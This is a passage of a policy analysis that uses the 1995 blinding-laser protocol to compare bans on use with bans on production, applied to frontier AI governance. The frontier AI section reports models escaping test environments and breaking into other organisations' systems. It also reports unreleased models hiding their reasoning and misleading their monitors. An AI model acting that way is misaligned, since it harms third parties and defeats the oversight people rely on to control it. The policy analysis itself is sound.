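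- In April 1991, 37 officials from 22 countries attended in a personal capacity. They disagreed about whether blinding soldiers with lasers was already illegal, but most wanted a new rule and suggested adding a protocol to the CCW.

Their governments were harder to persuade. Many officials accepted that the laws of war should protect civilians, but not that those laws should limit how an army could injure enemy soldiers in battle. A blinding laser was also hard to condemn on the usual grounds, because it does not kill and a soldier can aim it at one person.

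In 1993 France asked for the first review conference of the CCW, mainly to tighten the rules on landmines. Doswald-Beck credits persistent Swedish pressure for the plans allowing new protocols. In September 1994 the ICRC published a brochure whose cover showed soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War. This linked a new weapon to an older taboo, as Price and Tannenwald would expect. By January 1995, 25 countries supported a protocol.

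### The American reversal

The United States had been defending the weapons for years. In September 1988 the Army's Judge Advocate General, its chief lawyer, concluded that soldiers could lawfully use lasers to blind an enemy. His opinion, reproduced in ICRC's *United States, Memorandum of Law* (1988), described lasers as more humane than shells, mines and bullets, which had blinded many soldiers and often killed them. He thought it would be contradictory to forbid using a laser against a soldier walking ten metres from a tank when a laser aimed at the tank could lawfully blind the soldiers riding on it. He also cited Sweden's failed proposals as evidence that blinding lasers were lawful, because nobody would need a new rule if the weapons were already illegal.

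Campaigners disputed the claim that lasers were more humane. Peters (1996) wrote in *Blinding Laser Weapons* that conventional weapons such as rifles kill only about a quarter of the people they hit, and that about half of wounded soldiers return to duty within fifty days, whereas a soldier blinded by a laser never does. Human Rights Watch, for which Peters attended the review conference, also argued that an army would probably follow the laser with gunfire, so the laser would make killing easier rather than replace it.

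In January 1995, at the last preparatory meeting for the conference, the American delegate Michael Matheson opposed a protocol, saying the difficulties it would create for legitimate lasers outweighed "any arguable humanitarian benefits". The following month President Bill Clinton told three members of Congress that negotiating about lasers might divert attention from landmines. Peters finds this unconvincing, because the three were leading supporters of a landmine ban.

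That spring the Chinese company Norinco offered its laser for sale at an arms fair, and in May Human Rights Watch published details of ten American laser weapon programmes, five of them active. The most advanced was the Laser Countermeasure System, which soldiers would mount on a rifle. The Army described it as a weapon against optical equipment such as gun sights, but such weapons could often injure the eyes of people using the equipment. When a laser hits someone looking through binoculars, the lenses concentrate the beam, which burns the eye and leaves the binoculars undamaged.

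Doswald-Beck writes that the report, the press coverage and further contacts with the ICRC prompted a high-level Pentagon study of whether the weapons were desirable. Some officers already had doubts. Arkin reports that when the military sent three experimental lasers to Somalia in early 1995, the commander there, Lieutenant General Anthony Zinni, prohibited using them to dazzle people. On 31 July, 51 members of Congress wrote to Defense Secretary William Perry, urging him to prohibit deliberate blinding with lasers.

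The Army still signed a $16.8 million contract on 31 August for the first 50 rifle-mounted lasers and 25 training versions. The next day Perry announced that his department prohibited the use of lasers "specifically designed to cause permanent blindness of unenhanced vision" and supported negotiations on a ban. Jan Lodal, a senior Pentagon policy official, explained that many people were uncomfortable with blinding, whether or not it was legal, and that there were "no ascertainable military requirements" for it.

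In *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995), a second report published that month, Human Rights Watch welcomed the new policy but suspected that Perry had worded it to protect every existing programme. But on 5 October Perry's deputy ordered the Army to end one of them, the Laser Countermeasure System. Arkin puts the programme's expected cost at $250 million, and Peters at $275 million for about 2,500 weapons. A Pentagon spokesman said Perry wanted the United States to take the lead by "swearing off the development and use" of lasers intentionally designed to blind people.

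### What the wording protected

The review conference opened in Vienna on 25 September 1995. Wolfgang Hoffmann of Germany, who chaired the laser talks, set aside four half-days for them. The ICRC had wanted to prohibit blinding as a method of warfare, whatever the weapon. Several governments were willing to ban blinding with lasers but were uncomfortable with a rule that didn't name a weapon. The conference instead based the final definition of the banned weapon on Perry's announcement.

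The ban covered only lasers "specifically designed" to blind, so it exempted rangefinders, which can blind people but exist to measure distance. France took the phrase to mean designed exclusively to blind, which would have let a state keep a blinding laser by giving it a second function. The United States said the phrase also covered lasers that had blinding as one of several functions. The ICRC's representative argued that the ban shouldn't depend on an ambiguous word, and persuaded the delegates to write the American interpretation into the text.

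"Unenhanced vision" means sight with the naked eye, or with glasses or contact lenses. The American delegation explained that it had included this phrase so that the ban would not cover systems for countering optical equipment. Late in the talks, negotiators further protected these systems in Article 3, which exempts blinding that is an "incidental or collateral effect" of legitimate laser use. They specified that legitimate use includes using lasers against optical equipment.

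Doswald-Beck argues that the exemption can't excuse aiming a laser at a person with binoculars, because the injury would be direct and deliberate. Peters agrees but still considers the exemption significant. A government accused of blinding a soldier this way could say it was aiming at the binoculars, and the protocol doesn't provide for an investigation.

The hardest argument was about using ordinary lasers to blind people. Britain and the United States feared that a soldier who accidentally blinded someone with a rangefinder might face war crimes charges. Germany replied that the concern should be for the victims. One German draft would have banned ordering troops to blind people permanently with lasers, but China objected that it would not cover a soldier who did so on his own initiative. The compromise requires governments to take "all feasible precautions", including training, to avoid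 causing permanent blindness.

Delegates also had to define permanent blindness. Medical experts advised them that the standard eye-chart measurement was a poor guide to laser injuries, which can destroy parts of the retina. A few delegations insisted on a numerical threshold anyway, so that states could establish whether someone had violated the protocol. One added that its weapons designers needed the threshold, which suggests it expected them to keep working on lasers close to the limit.

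### Why the ban covered selling but not making

Austria proposed the ban on transfer, arguing that a party could otherwise supply the weapons to a state outside the protocol, which might well use them. Several governments were reluctant to complicate the talks, but most delegations supported Austria, and the reluctant governments' delegations asked for new instructions. The provision was still in doubt on 3 October and went into the text two days later.

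The ban on transfer limited the spread of blinding lasers but still allowed states to build them for their own forces. It mattered more to China, where a company was already advertising its laser abroad, than to the United States, which was buying lasers for its own army.

Ten states wanted to ban production as well. Four opposed this, arguing that it would require verification and that there was no time to negotiate the issue. Hoffmann also thought a production ban would need intrusive inspections.

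A production ban would have been difficult to verify. Human Rights Watch, which wanted one, acknowledged that some rangefinders had technical specifications close to those of laser weapons and differed most clearly in their purpose. Vaynman and Volpe's theory predicts trouble when inspectors can't easily tell military technology from civilian, and here they would have had to tell a banned military device from a permitted one. But states had banned the production of biological weapons without inspections, and the laser protocol has no provisions for verifying its transfer ban either. The four opponents could have accepted an unverified production ban if they had wanted one.

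The conference really was short of time, but partly because it gave priority to landmines, which most delegates had come to discuss. The shortage also helped defeat a much milder Austrian proposal, strongly supported by India, for parties to consult one another about compliance problems.

In its final declaration, the conference recognised "the need for achieving the total prohibition of blinding laser weapons". The states that wanted a production ban recorded that a later conference could return to it, but no review conference since has added one.

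### China's late decision

Before the conference, China had said little about lasers except that delegates should concentrate on landmines. Hoffmann and several governments asked the Chinese beforehand for their support. On 26 September, at the first session on lasers, China's representative said his country was ready to negotiate. At the end of the conference, the Chinese delegate welcomed the protocol, said it would make war less cruel, and urged all states to ratify it.

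Doswald-Beck doesn't explain why China decided to take part, but Johnston's research on the test ban suggests that China may have wanted to avoid blame for blocking a treaty that nearly everyone else supported. The United States had dropped its opposition less than four weeks earlier, so China could no longer leave the blocking to Washington. The timing also fits a second explanation, that China may have been reassured by the American change that its main rival would not field these weapons.

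### The ban since 1995

Soon after the conference, the Army's lawyers tried to read the protocol narrowly. W. Hays Parks, who had prepared the 1988 opinion, wrote in November 1995 that the parties had banned only mass blinding and had not made it illegal to blind an individual enemy soldier with a laser. Senator Patrick Leahy and Representative Lane Evans, who had campaigned for the ban, protested to Perry.

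Perry rejected Parks's interpretation in May 1996. He acknowledged that the protocol allowed research, development and production, but said the Pentagon had "no intent to spend money developing weapons we are prohibited from using". A ban on use can stop production without mentioning it if the government intends to obey the ban and sees no need for the weapon in retaliation. The main producers of poison gas thought they needed it for retaliation after 1925, so they kept making it. The United States also promised to observe the ban on using blinding lasers "at all times", which went beyond what the protocol required.

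The protocol took effect on 30 July 1998. China joined that year and the United States in 2009. By March 2025 it had 111 parties, according to UNODA's *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW*, compared with 128 for the convention itself.

Mines Action Canada's *Lessons from Protocol IV on Blinding Laser Weapons* (2014), a memorandum urging diplomats to ban autonomous weapons, credits the protocol with halting the American and Chinese weapons and says nobody has used blinding lasers in any conflict. The United States did cancel its weapon. The evidence about China is weaker, because Doswald-Beck mentions only "indications" that Norinco had withdrawn its laser from the market, and no inspectors could check whether it had.

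It is also hard to be sure that nobody has used such weapons. *Blinding weapons*, a collection of reports on a laser safety website, includes several allegations. One concerns the Iran-Iraq war in the 1980s, before the ban. According to a document attributed to the CIA, Iraqi lasers injured the eyes of more than 4,000 Iranian soldiers, though the document's origin is hard to establish. The lasers may have been tank rangefinders, and Iraqi troops may have deliberately aimed some of them at people.

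The other main allegations come from Ukraine, whose border service said in October 2018 that Russian-led forces had used blinding lasers against its troops seven times since 2014. At least five of the injured had almost fully recovered their sight. Several had been looking through binoculars or similar devices, so the exemption for optical equipment could apply even if investigators proved that Russian-led forces had used lasers.

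Radio Free Asia's *Philippine Coast Guard says Chinese vessel blinded crew with laser* (2023) covers a February incident in the South China Sea. The coast guard said the laser had temporarily blinded its crew, while China said its own crew had used a speed detector and a pointer. In December 2026 a Facebook user claimed that a Chinese navy ship had blinded a Filipino soldier with a laser, but VERA Files' *NO report of Chinese ship hitting BRP Sierra Madre personnel with laser* (2026) found the claim to be fake.

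Nobody has publicly proved a violation in any of these cases. A doctor can recognise a laser burn on the retina, but the burn does not show whether it came from a weapon designed to blind or an ordinary rangefinder. The use of a blinding laser is therefore much harder to prove than the use of gas.

Armies can still build and use dazzlers, lasers meant to impair sight only temporarily. American troops in Iraq used them to warn drivers approaching checkpoints. The protocol permits dazzlers because it covers only permanent blindness, but Doswald-Beck points out that a laser that dazzles at one distance will blind at a closer one.

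Governments are also investing in high-energy lasers that destroy equipment. Chapple's *Magic Bullet?* reports that some armed forces have deployed lasers against drones. In August 2026 the American military used one to shoot down three drug-cartel drones in Texas, according to Stone's *US military uses laser to down 3 Mexican cartel drones near border* (2026). A few days later, the US Navy's top officer ordered the service to get such weapons to sailors as soon as possible, according to Ceder's *Faster fielding of laser weapons key to future fights* (2026). Matheson's fear that a protocol would hamper legitimate lasers has not come true, partly because American negotiators obtained the exemptions they wanted.

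### Why the builders gave way

Many of the early supporters endorsed a protocol because it required little of them. Of the 25 countries that supported one in January 1995, only Britain, France, Germany and Russia were on Human Rights Watch's list of states with reported laser weapon programmes. The others had no known programme to give up.

The United States gave up more by endorsing the ban. It cancelled a weapon two days after its negotiators had finished most of the protocol's difficult wording, although that wording would have let it argue that the weapon was lawful. Even if other states had rejected that argument, the protocol did not forbid production, so a government that wanted only diplomatic credit would have kept the contract.

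But the United States gave up little. The whole programme would have cost roughly a thousandth of the Pentagon's annual budget, which was then about $250 billion. After more than twenty years and an estimated $400 million of research and testing, the United States had not fully fielded any laser weapon of this kind. People who worked on the programmes told Human Rights Watch that the weapons had very limited military value, partly because long-range guided weapons could do more. Realists can therefore cite this case as evidence that states ban weapons they don't need.

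Norm entrepreneurship explains the timing better than low military value does. The lasers were no more useful in January 1995, when the United States opposed a ban, than in September. Between those months, campaigners published details of secretive programmes and members of Congress demanded a change. That pressure seems to have strengthened officials who already had doubts, much as foreign pressure did in Putnam's account of the Bonn summit. Perry found little support among senior officers for blinding as a useful or appropriate method of warfare, so the moral and military objections are hard to separate.

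There are two reasons not to give campaigners all the credit. The fullest accounts of the reversal come from people on their side, since Doswald-Beck worked for the ICRC and Peters and Arkin consulted for Human Rights Watch. The United States also had a selfish reason to want a ban, because its forces relied heavily on optical equipment and the Marine Corps worried that enemy lasers could permanently blind marines who used it. When the Pentagon announced the cancellation, its spokesman cited an opportunity to stop the "proliferation of a new and dangerous weapon". A purely moral objection to blinding would not explain why American negotiators then protected the lasers their forces valued.

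The United States became less determined to keep its blinding laser once a Chinese company was selling one, whereas a hedging government should have become more determined, especially without inspections. One likely reason is that a blinding laser gives its owner little protection against an enemy's. In the earlier illustration, building a weapon cost 1 unit and reduced the loss from an enemy's attack from 20 units to 5. If a state's own laser reduced that loss only from 20 to 19, building it would not be worthwhile as insurance, however likely the attack. The United States could also answer a laser attack with its other weapons, which was its plan for biological attacks after 1969.

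## Frontier AI: where building ends and use begins

The laser protocol could leave production legal because a blinding laser hurts nobody until someone aims it, and the protocol forbids that separate act. A similar rule for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, would need to forbid an act separate from building the model. Public release is the obvious candidate, but developers use their models before releasing them, and some of the worst accidents so far happened during tests.

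### From training to public release

A developer trains a model by running huge amounts of data through thousands of specialised chips, usually for months. This produces a file of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model responds. At first the model only learns to predict text, which can't affect anything outside the training system. Later, developers let it practise tasks with software tools and reward it for success, so it starts taking actions before training ends. Outsiders can see the data centre and estimate how much power it draws, but they can't see what the model is learning.

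Developers also test what the model can do, including whether it can break into computer systems. They try to isolate these tests, but in 2026 several models reached outside systems. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, hacked into the AI company Hugging Face. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. The nerve gas that killed sheep in Utah drifted off the test range, whereas these models broke into other people's systems. Outsiders usually learn about such an incident only if the victim notices or the developer discloses it.

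Developers then use many of their models internally. In August 2026 Anthropic described an unreleased "Model 2", which its staff used heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company as saying it had no plans to release the model externally. When a model writes code or data for training its successor, the company is using one model and developing the next at the same time. A flaw the first model introduces, by mistake or otherwise, could pass into the second.

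This stage is also the hardest to observe. In a September 2026 letter to the Senate, the advocacy group ARI and its allies complained that neither the public nor lawmakers had "any meaningful insight" into what unreleased models could do (ARI, 2026). The public knows about Model 2 because Anthropic chose to describe it.

In a limited release, the developer gives selected outsiders access. OpenAI planned to release its Astra model broadly but to restrict its most powerful cybersecurity capabilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). A tester could misuse those capabilities or have an account stolen by someone who would. Militaries can also be selected customers. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to deploy their technology on its classified networks, according to the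 White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). The public knows the agreements exist but can't see what the models do on those networks.

Public release exposes a model to the largest number of people who might misuse it, but it also lets independent researchers test it and publish what they find. A developer can still block users or withdraw the model if it runs on the developer's own servers, but can't recall copies of published weights.

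For most weapons, use was the stage outsiders could observe best, so a ban on use alone had some chance of working. A model's public release is just as visible, but the model is used a lot before then.

### Why a trained model is like a stockpile

Running a model takes much less computing than training it. Models take in and produce text in short pieces called tokens. By a standard approximation, training takes 6 arithmetic operations per weight for each token of data, while generating a token takes 2. Chips that trained a model on D tokens could therefore generate about 3D tokens in the same time.

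If training a model on 15 trillion tokens took 90 days, the same chips could then generate up to 500 billion tokens a day. At 50 tokens a second per copy, or 4.3 million a day, that is enough for more than 100,000 copies working at once. Chips are less efficient at generating text than at training, but even a tenth of that output would support more than 10,000 copies.

When a developer finishes training a model, it has both a stockpile and the means to use it. Its breakout time is the time it takes to load the weights, probably minutes or hours. By contrast, an army with a stockpile of poison gas still had to move it to the front and prepare its own troops to fight in it.

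The comparison with chemical weapons has limits. Unlike nerve gas, a dangerous model can also be used to write software or prove theorems, so destroying it destroys something useful. A developer also may not know everything its model can do, whereas an army knows what is in its shells.

Theft is more serious for models than for shells. The 2024 RAND report *Securing AI Model Weights* listed 38 ways an attacker might steal weights. A thief who copies the file gets the model's full capability and can try to remove the safeguards. The original stays in place, so the owner may not notice. Even if a government keeps its promise never to deploy a model, a rival that made no such promise could steal it and use it.

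Stored weapons have also killed people without anyone ordering their use, as when bombing released gas at Bari and a leak released anthrax at Sverdlovsk. A model used inside a company may already have access to code, accounts and networks, so if its developers lose control of it, it can do damage even if nobody has decided to release it. A government that keeps a powerful model as a hedge against a rival therefore also risks harm from the model itself.

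### What the European Union bans and whom it exempts

The European Union's AI Act is the best-known law that bans particular uses of AI. As adopted in 2024, Article 5 covers eight practices:

- manipulating people, for example subliminally, in ways likely to cause significant harm;
- exploiting someone's age, disability or poverty to similar effect;
- social scoring, which rates people on their behaviour or character and leads to unjustified treatment;
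- predicting that a person will commit a crime solely from a profile or personality traits;
- scraping faces indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras to build recognition databases;
- inferring emotions at work or school, except for medical or safety reasons;
- using biometric data to infer such things as race, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation;
- identifying people in public places in real time for law enforcement, with exceptions such as searches for missing people.

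For the first seven, the act forbids selling the system in the EU, putting it into service there or using it. For the last, it forbids only the use. It doesn't forbid developing any of them, so the EU has drawn almost the same line as the laser protocol. The EU's line is looser in one respect, because the protocol bans transfer to anyone, while a European company can build a prohibited system in the EU and sell it abroad.

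The article also applies to practices rather than to general-purpose models. If the same model translated a letter and guessed a stranger's religion from a photograph, the article would apply only to the second use.

Article 2 of the EU AI Act excludes AI that governments or companies use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A security service could therefore do most of what Article 5 forbids without breaking the act, though other laws might stop it. The EU's treaties leave national security to its member states, so the exclusion isn't necessarily hypocritical. But those states negotiated it, and they are buying military AI.

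The article also excludes research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service, but this exclusion doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions. An experiment that was meant to stay sealed but broke into another company's network is hard to classify as either sealed testing or a real-world test.

Some duties under the EU's AI Act apply before a model is released. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks once a general-purpose model's training passes 10²⁵ operations, or once it knows that it will. Developers of such models must also assess and reduce serious risks. The act's preamble exempts some models used only for internal processes, but not those with "systemic risk", and the act presumes that any model above this threshold has such risk. A company that used such a model only to help build the next one could still argue that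 the duties didn't apply, because it had never placed the model on the market.

### American promises and bills

The United States has no comparable federal law. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that lets the government vet the most advanced systems for national security risks for up to a month before public release. Developers can decline, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday. The details are confidential, and ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to publish them because outsiders otherwise can't tell what the government checks. Klare's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026) notes that faster adoption of advanced AI is also a stated aim of both this order and a national security memorandum that followed a few days later.

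On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It asks the companies to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training as well as deployment. An internal team and then an outside auditor check that these controls work, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports. The companies also agreed to ensure that their models don't hack into systems, which several models had recently done.

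The accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding", and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as formalising self-regulation. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed it but called it only "a start".

It also had no deadlines until the White House announced some on 3 December. Each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story, adds that the companies "will aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the same date. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company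 could meet every December deadline and still complete its next model before an auditor had reported on the previous one.

A competent outside auditor could still make the promise more informative, because a company with something to hide has more to fear from an audit. But the companies hire the auditors themselves, and the accord has no penalty for ignoring their findings.

A 2025 California law requires the largest developers to send the state's emergency services office regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. The office has to rely on what the developers report.

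Members of Congress have proposed stronger rules but disagree about at what stage the government should step in. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts. Three other proposals appear in *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (Roll Call, 2026), *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) and *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026).

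| Proposal in 2026 | Where it intervenes | Main power |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as revised | Mainly release | Government can block dangerous models, but sets no binding safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Release | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| Senate negotiators' draft, September | Release | Government can block unsafe models; overrides state laws |
| "Kill switch" bill, July | A model already running | Homeland Security can order a shutdown in certain emergencies |
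| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Internal use, release and the pace of progress | Government tests models before internal or external deployment, and can require limits on how fast capabilities grow |
| Sanders bill, September | The technology itself | Permanent ban on artificial superintelligence |

Most of these would act when a model leaves the company or after something has gone wrong. The SAFE AI Act is unusual because it treats internal deployment as a form of use that needs its own check. Under the act, a regulator could also cap capability growth or the resources that go into building models, and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues write that the regulator could, in effect, ban fully automated AI research. They consider the act the strongest of the three bills they compare, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start, although the commerce secretary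 could issue emergency halt orders almost immediately. Only one Republican has backed the act so far.

### Chinese rules at the point of release

China regulates generative AI mainly when a company offers it to the public. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, require providers to follow content limits and train on lawfully obtained data. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, the provider must also pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the internet regulator. The measures exempt companies and research institutes that develop and use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China.

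These rules are binding, unlike the American accord, and they let officials stop a release. But their main purpose is to control what citizens read, and they barely restrict a laboratory's private use of its strongest model.

In its Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi Jinping announced in October 2023, the Chinese government also asks countries to ensure that AI in general always remains under human control. Chinese standards bodies published a safety framework in 2025 that lists loss of control as a risk. As with autonomous weapons, China supports a principle about how people use the technology and leaves development largely unrestricted. This position looks less like a manoeuvre aimed at foreigners because Beijing also regulates its own companies at the point of release.

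### What governments endorse together and pay for separately

Governments have met regularly since 2023 to issue joint statements on AI. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the first, the Bletchley Declaration, in Britain that November. The declaration warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models but didn't limit what anyone could build.

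In Seoul in May 2024, ministers agreed to work on thresholds for severe risks. Sixteen companies, including one Chinese developer, went further and said they would not "develop or deploy" a model if they couldn't keep its risks below limits they would set themselves. The governments made no equivalent promise about their own programmes.

Later meetings put more emphasis on growth. MeriTalk contrasts Bletchley's focus on safety with the declaration from New Delhi in February 2026, which stressed "industry-led voluntary measures" and policies that support innovation. The American delegation used that summit to promote AI exports and reject global governance, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). That September, a G20 meeting in North Carolina produced *The AI Prosperity Compact* (reproduced by the G20 Research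 Group, 2026), which begins with productivity, competitiveness and scientific progress.

| Meeting | What the joint text emphasised | An example of the host's public spending |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | Shared concern about severe risks | £300 million for AI supercomputers, up from £100 million before the summit |
| Seoul, 2024 | Safety, innovation and inclusion | 10.1 trillion won for AI in the 2026 budget, about three times the previous year's |
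| Paris, 2025 | Open, inclusive and sustainable AI | About €2.5 billion for AI under the France 2030 plan |
| New Delhi, 2026 | Security, voluntary measures and innovation | 103.7 billion rupees for a national AI programme approved in 2024 |
| G20 in North Carolina, 2026 | Growth and industry | $13.4 billion requested for military autonomy in the 2026 fiscal year |

China, which endorsed the Bletchley and Paris texts, set up a state-backed AI investment fund of about 60 billion yuan in January 2025. These sums cover different things, and some of the money pays for safety work, so comparing them doesn't show which governments are more sincere. None of the five hosts broke a promise by spending, because none of the texts called for them to spend less.

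Even so, the Paris summit is a small piece of evidence that the declarations are more than empty talk. The United States and Britain declined to sign its statement, which had no legal force. The American vice-president, JD Vance, warned there against excessive regulation, while Britain said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't sufficiently address national security. If signing had no consequences, both would probably have signed. They may have expected others to quote the text back at them later, as Schimmelfennig's account of rhetorical entrapment would predict.

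The United States and China made a more practical agreement in September 2026, at the end of a three-day summit in Washington. They would set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. This was two months before their understanding about human involvement in military decisions. If a model from one country broke into systems in the other, the channel could help officials quickly establish that nobody had ordered an attack. But it requires little of either country, becomes useful only after something has gone wrong, and doesn't limit training, testing or internal use.

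### Models that stay inside the company

In November 2026, more than two dozen people familiar with debates at Anthropic and OpenAI described the companies' unreleased models. Many employees no longer believed these models could be released safely, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). The sources said the models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some had hidden their reasoning or written misleading explanations for the people monitoring them.

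Staff were debating whether to reserve future models for internal use, and some wanted the companies to stop training new ones. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and the company might slow down or hold back even at a cost. Anthropic had already delayed the first phase of a recent model's training to improve security.

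The sources are anonymous, and worried employees may be more willing than others to talk to a reporter. But the companies' own disclosures about escaped models support the main point, and Anthropic concedes in its reply that a model can be dangerous before release.

A ban on release would still keep the models away from millions of potential misusers, and it might slow development by cutting off revenue. Governments paid for their poison gas out of taxes, but AI companies earn much of their money from customers. A company could get around this by selling the results of a model's work instead of access to the model. Unreleased models have already produced valuable results.

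The ban would also leave the reason for building in place. Marks, an Anthropic researcher who resigned in September 2026, said companies kept going because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors, according to Fortune (2026). The second motive is hedging, by companies rather than states. Under a ban on release, each company would still worry about what its rivals were training in private, and would have less evidence because it could no longer test their products. Governments would be in the same position with one another. Any government could sincerely support the ban while keeping its strongest models in closed laboratories and using them every day to build stronger ones.

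## Commitments on frontier AI that would cost a government something

A government could ban the release of powerful models and lose little, as long as its companies kept building and using them in private. Five questions help show whether a pledge on frontier AI would require a government to give up more than that. They come from the three explanations for why governments endorse bans on things they keep building, since each predicts different answers.

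### Five questions to ask of a pledge

| Question | If the pledge is cheap talk | If the government is hedging | If campaigners or other states have persuaded it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the pledge cover a system the government has or plans? | No, or a loose definition lets the system out | Yes | Yes |
| Does it give up money or an option? | No | Only if rivals give up the same | Sometimes, whatever rivals do |
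| Can others see a breach? | The government avoids inspections | It wants to inspect rivals and may accept inspections in return | It may accept a ban that nobody can check |
| Does the pledge bind if a rival refuses? | Perhaps, since it costs nothing | No | Often |
| Who at home can enforce it? | Nobody | Somebody, as long as the government can withdraw | Legislators, courts or campaigners |

Most frontier models belong to companies, so a government "has" a system here if it regulates the system's developer or buys that developer's services.

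What matters most about a pledge is whether it covers a real system and what the government gives up by making it, because other governments learn very little from a promise not to build something the government never wanted. A government that makes its pledge depend on what its rivals do may still be sincere, like several of the states that reserved a right to retaliate with gas.

### A weak pledge and a stronger one

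In Shenzhen in November 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi reached an understanding that humans should be involved in military decisions made with AI. This is a weak pledge. It covers autonomous weapons that both countries are developing, but most of it applies only to "major" actions or operations, and either government could decide that its own systems fall below that level. Neither has said it will cancel a programme or cut a budget. Each gives up the option of starting a major operation with no human involved, which few commanders would want to do anyway.

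Other countries would struggle to detect a breach of the understanding, because a strike looks the same whether a person or a program chose the target. Nobody has said whether one side may ignore the understanding if the other breaks it. No legislature has voted on it, so no court could hold either president to it. Leaders making an empty promise would produce something like this, but two leaders who sincerely feared losing control of a war might also begin with a statement this vague.

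The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would be a stronger pledge if it became law. It would cover models that American companies already use internally as well as those they release. The companies would lose time and sales, and the government would lose the option of letting them build as fast as they can. The size of the government's loss would depend on the regulator, which could limit the growth of capabilities but wouldn't have to.

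The act would reassure Americans more than rivals, because American officials would test the models themselves and could see many breaches that Chinese officials could not. Companies would have to obey the act whatever China did, and a regulator and the courts could enforce it until Congress repealed it. A government that was only hedging would be reluctant to accept such a law without a Chinese equivalent. If Congress passed it anyway, that would suggest that voters, campaigners or the companies' own warnings had changed lawmakers' minds.

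### Proposals from inside the companies

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signatures on the day it appeared (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and later reached 1,171. The signatories included Anthropic's Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They warned that companies could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone could understand or control.

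They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but they did not ask for a slowdown. Agreeing could cost a government only a research budget, so it would be a weak signal at first. It might constrain the government more later, because a government that had helped to invent a way of checking limits could no longer refuse them as impossible to check.

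In September, Amodei (2026) went further, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models so that work on the risks can keep up. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing, independent evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that builds AI, and powers to pace the frontier as a whole.

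The speed limit is a waiting period, and Lifland (2026) quotes the full clause in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve future frontier models, and an agency could lengthen the wait substantially. This is a temporary ban on using a finished model for development, so it avoids the main weakness of a ban on release.

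Lifland works for the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. In its model, a 60-to-90-day wait from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are median estimates with wide ranges, and they assume that the wait applies to every small improvement. If it applied only to "significantly" stronger models, a company could improve its models in many small steps and never have to wait.

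Anthropic has begun a shorter version on its own. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next, and has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Lifland estimates that the 14-day wait, if it continued as AI research became automated, would delay full automation by about two weeks. The six-week postponement would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime.

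### Regulatory capture and gifts to rivals

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits on frontier AI* (2026). The phrase describes companies that shape the rules for their own industry, often to keep out competitors. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks's alternative, from September, was to rely on product liability rather than a system of approvals.

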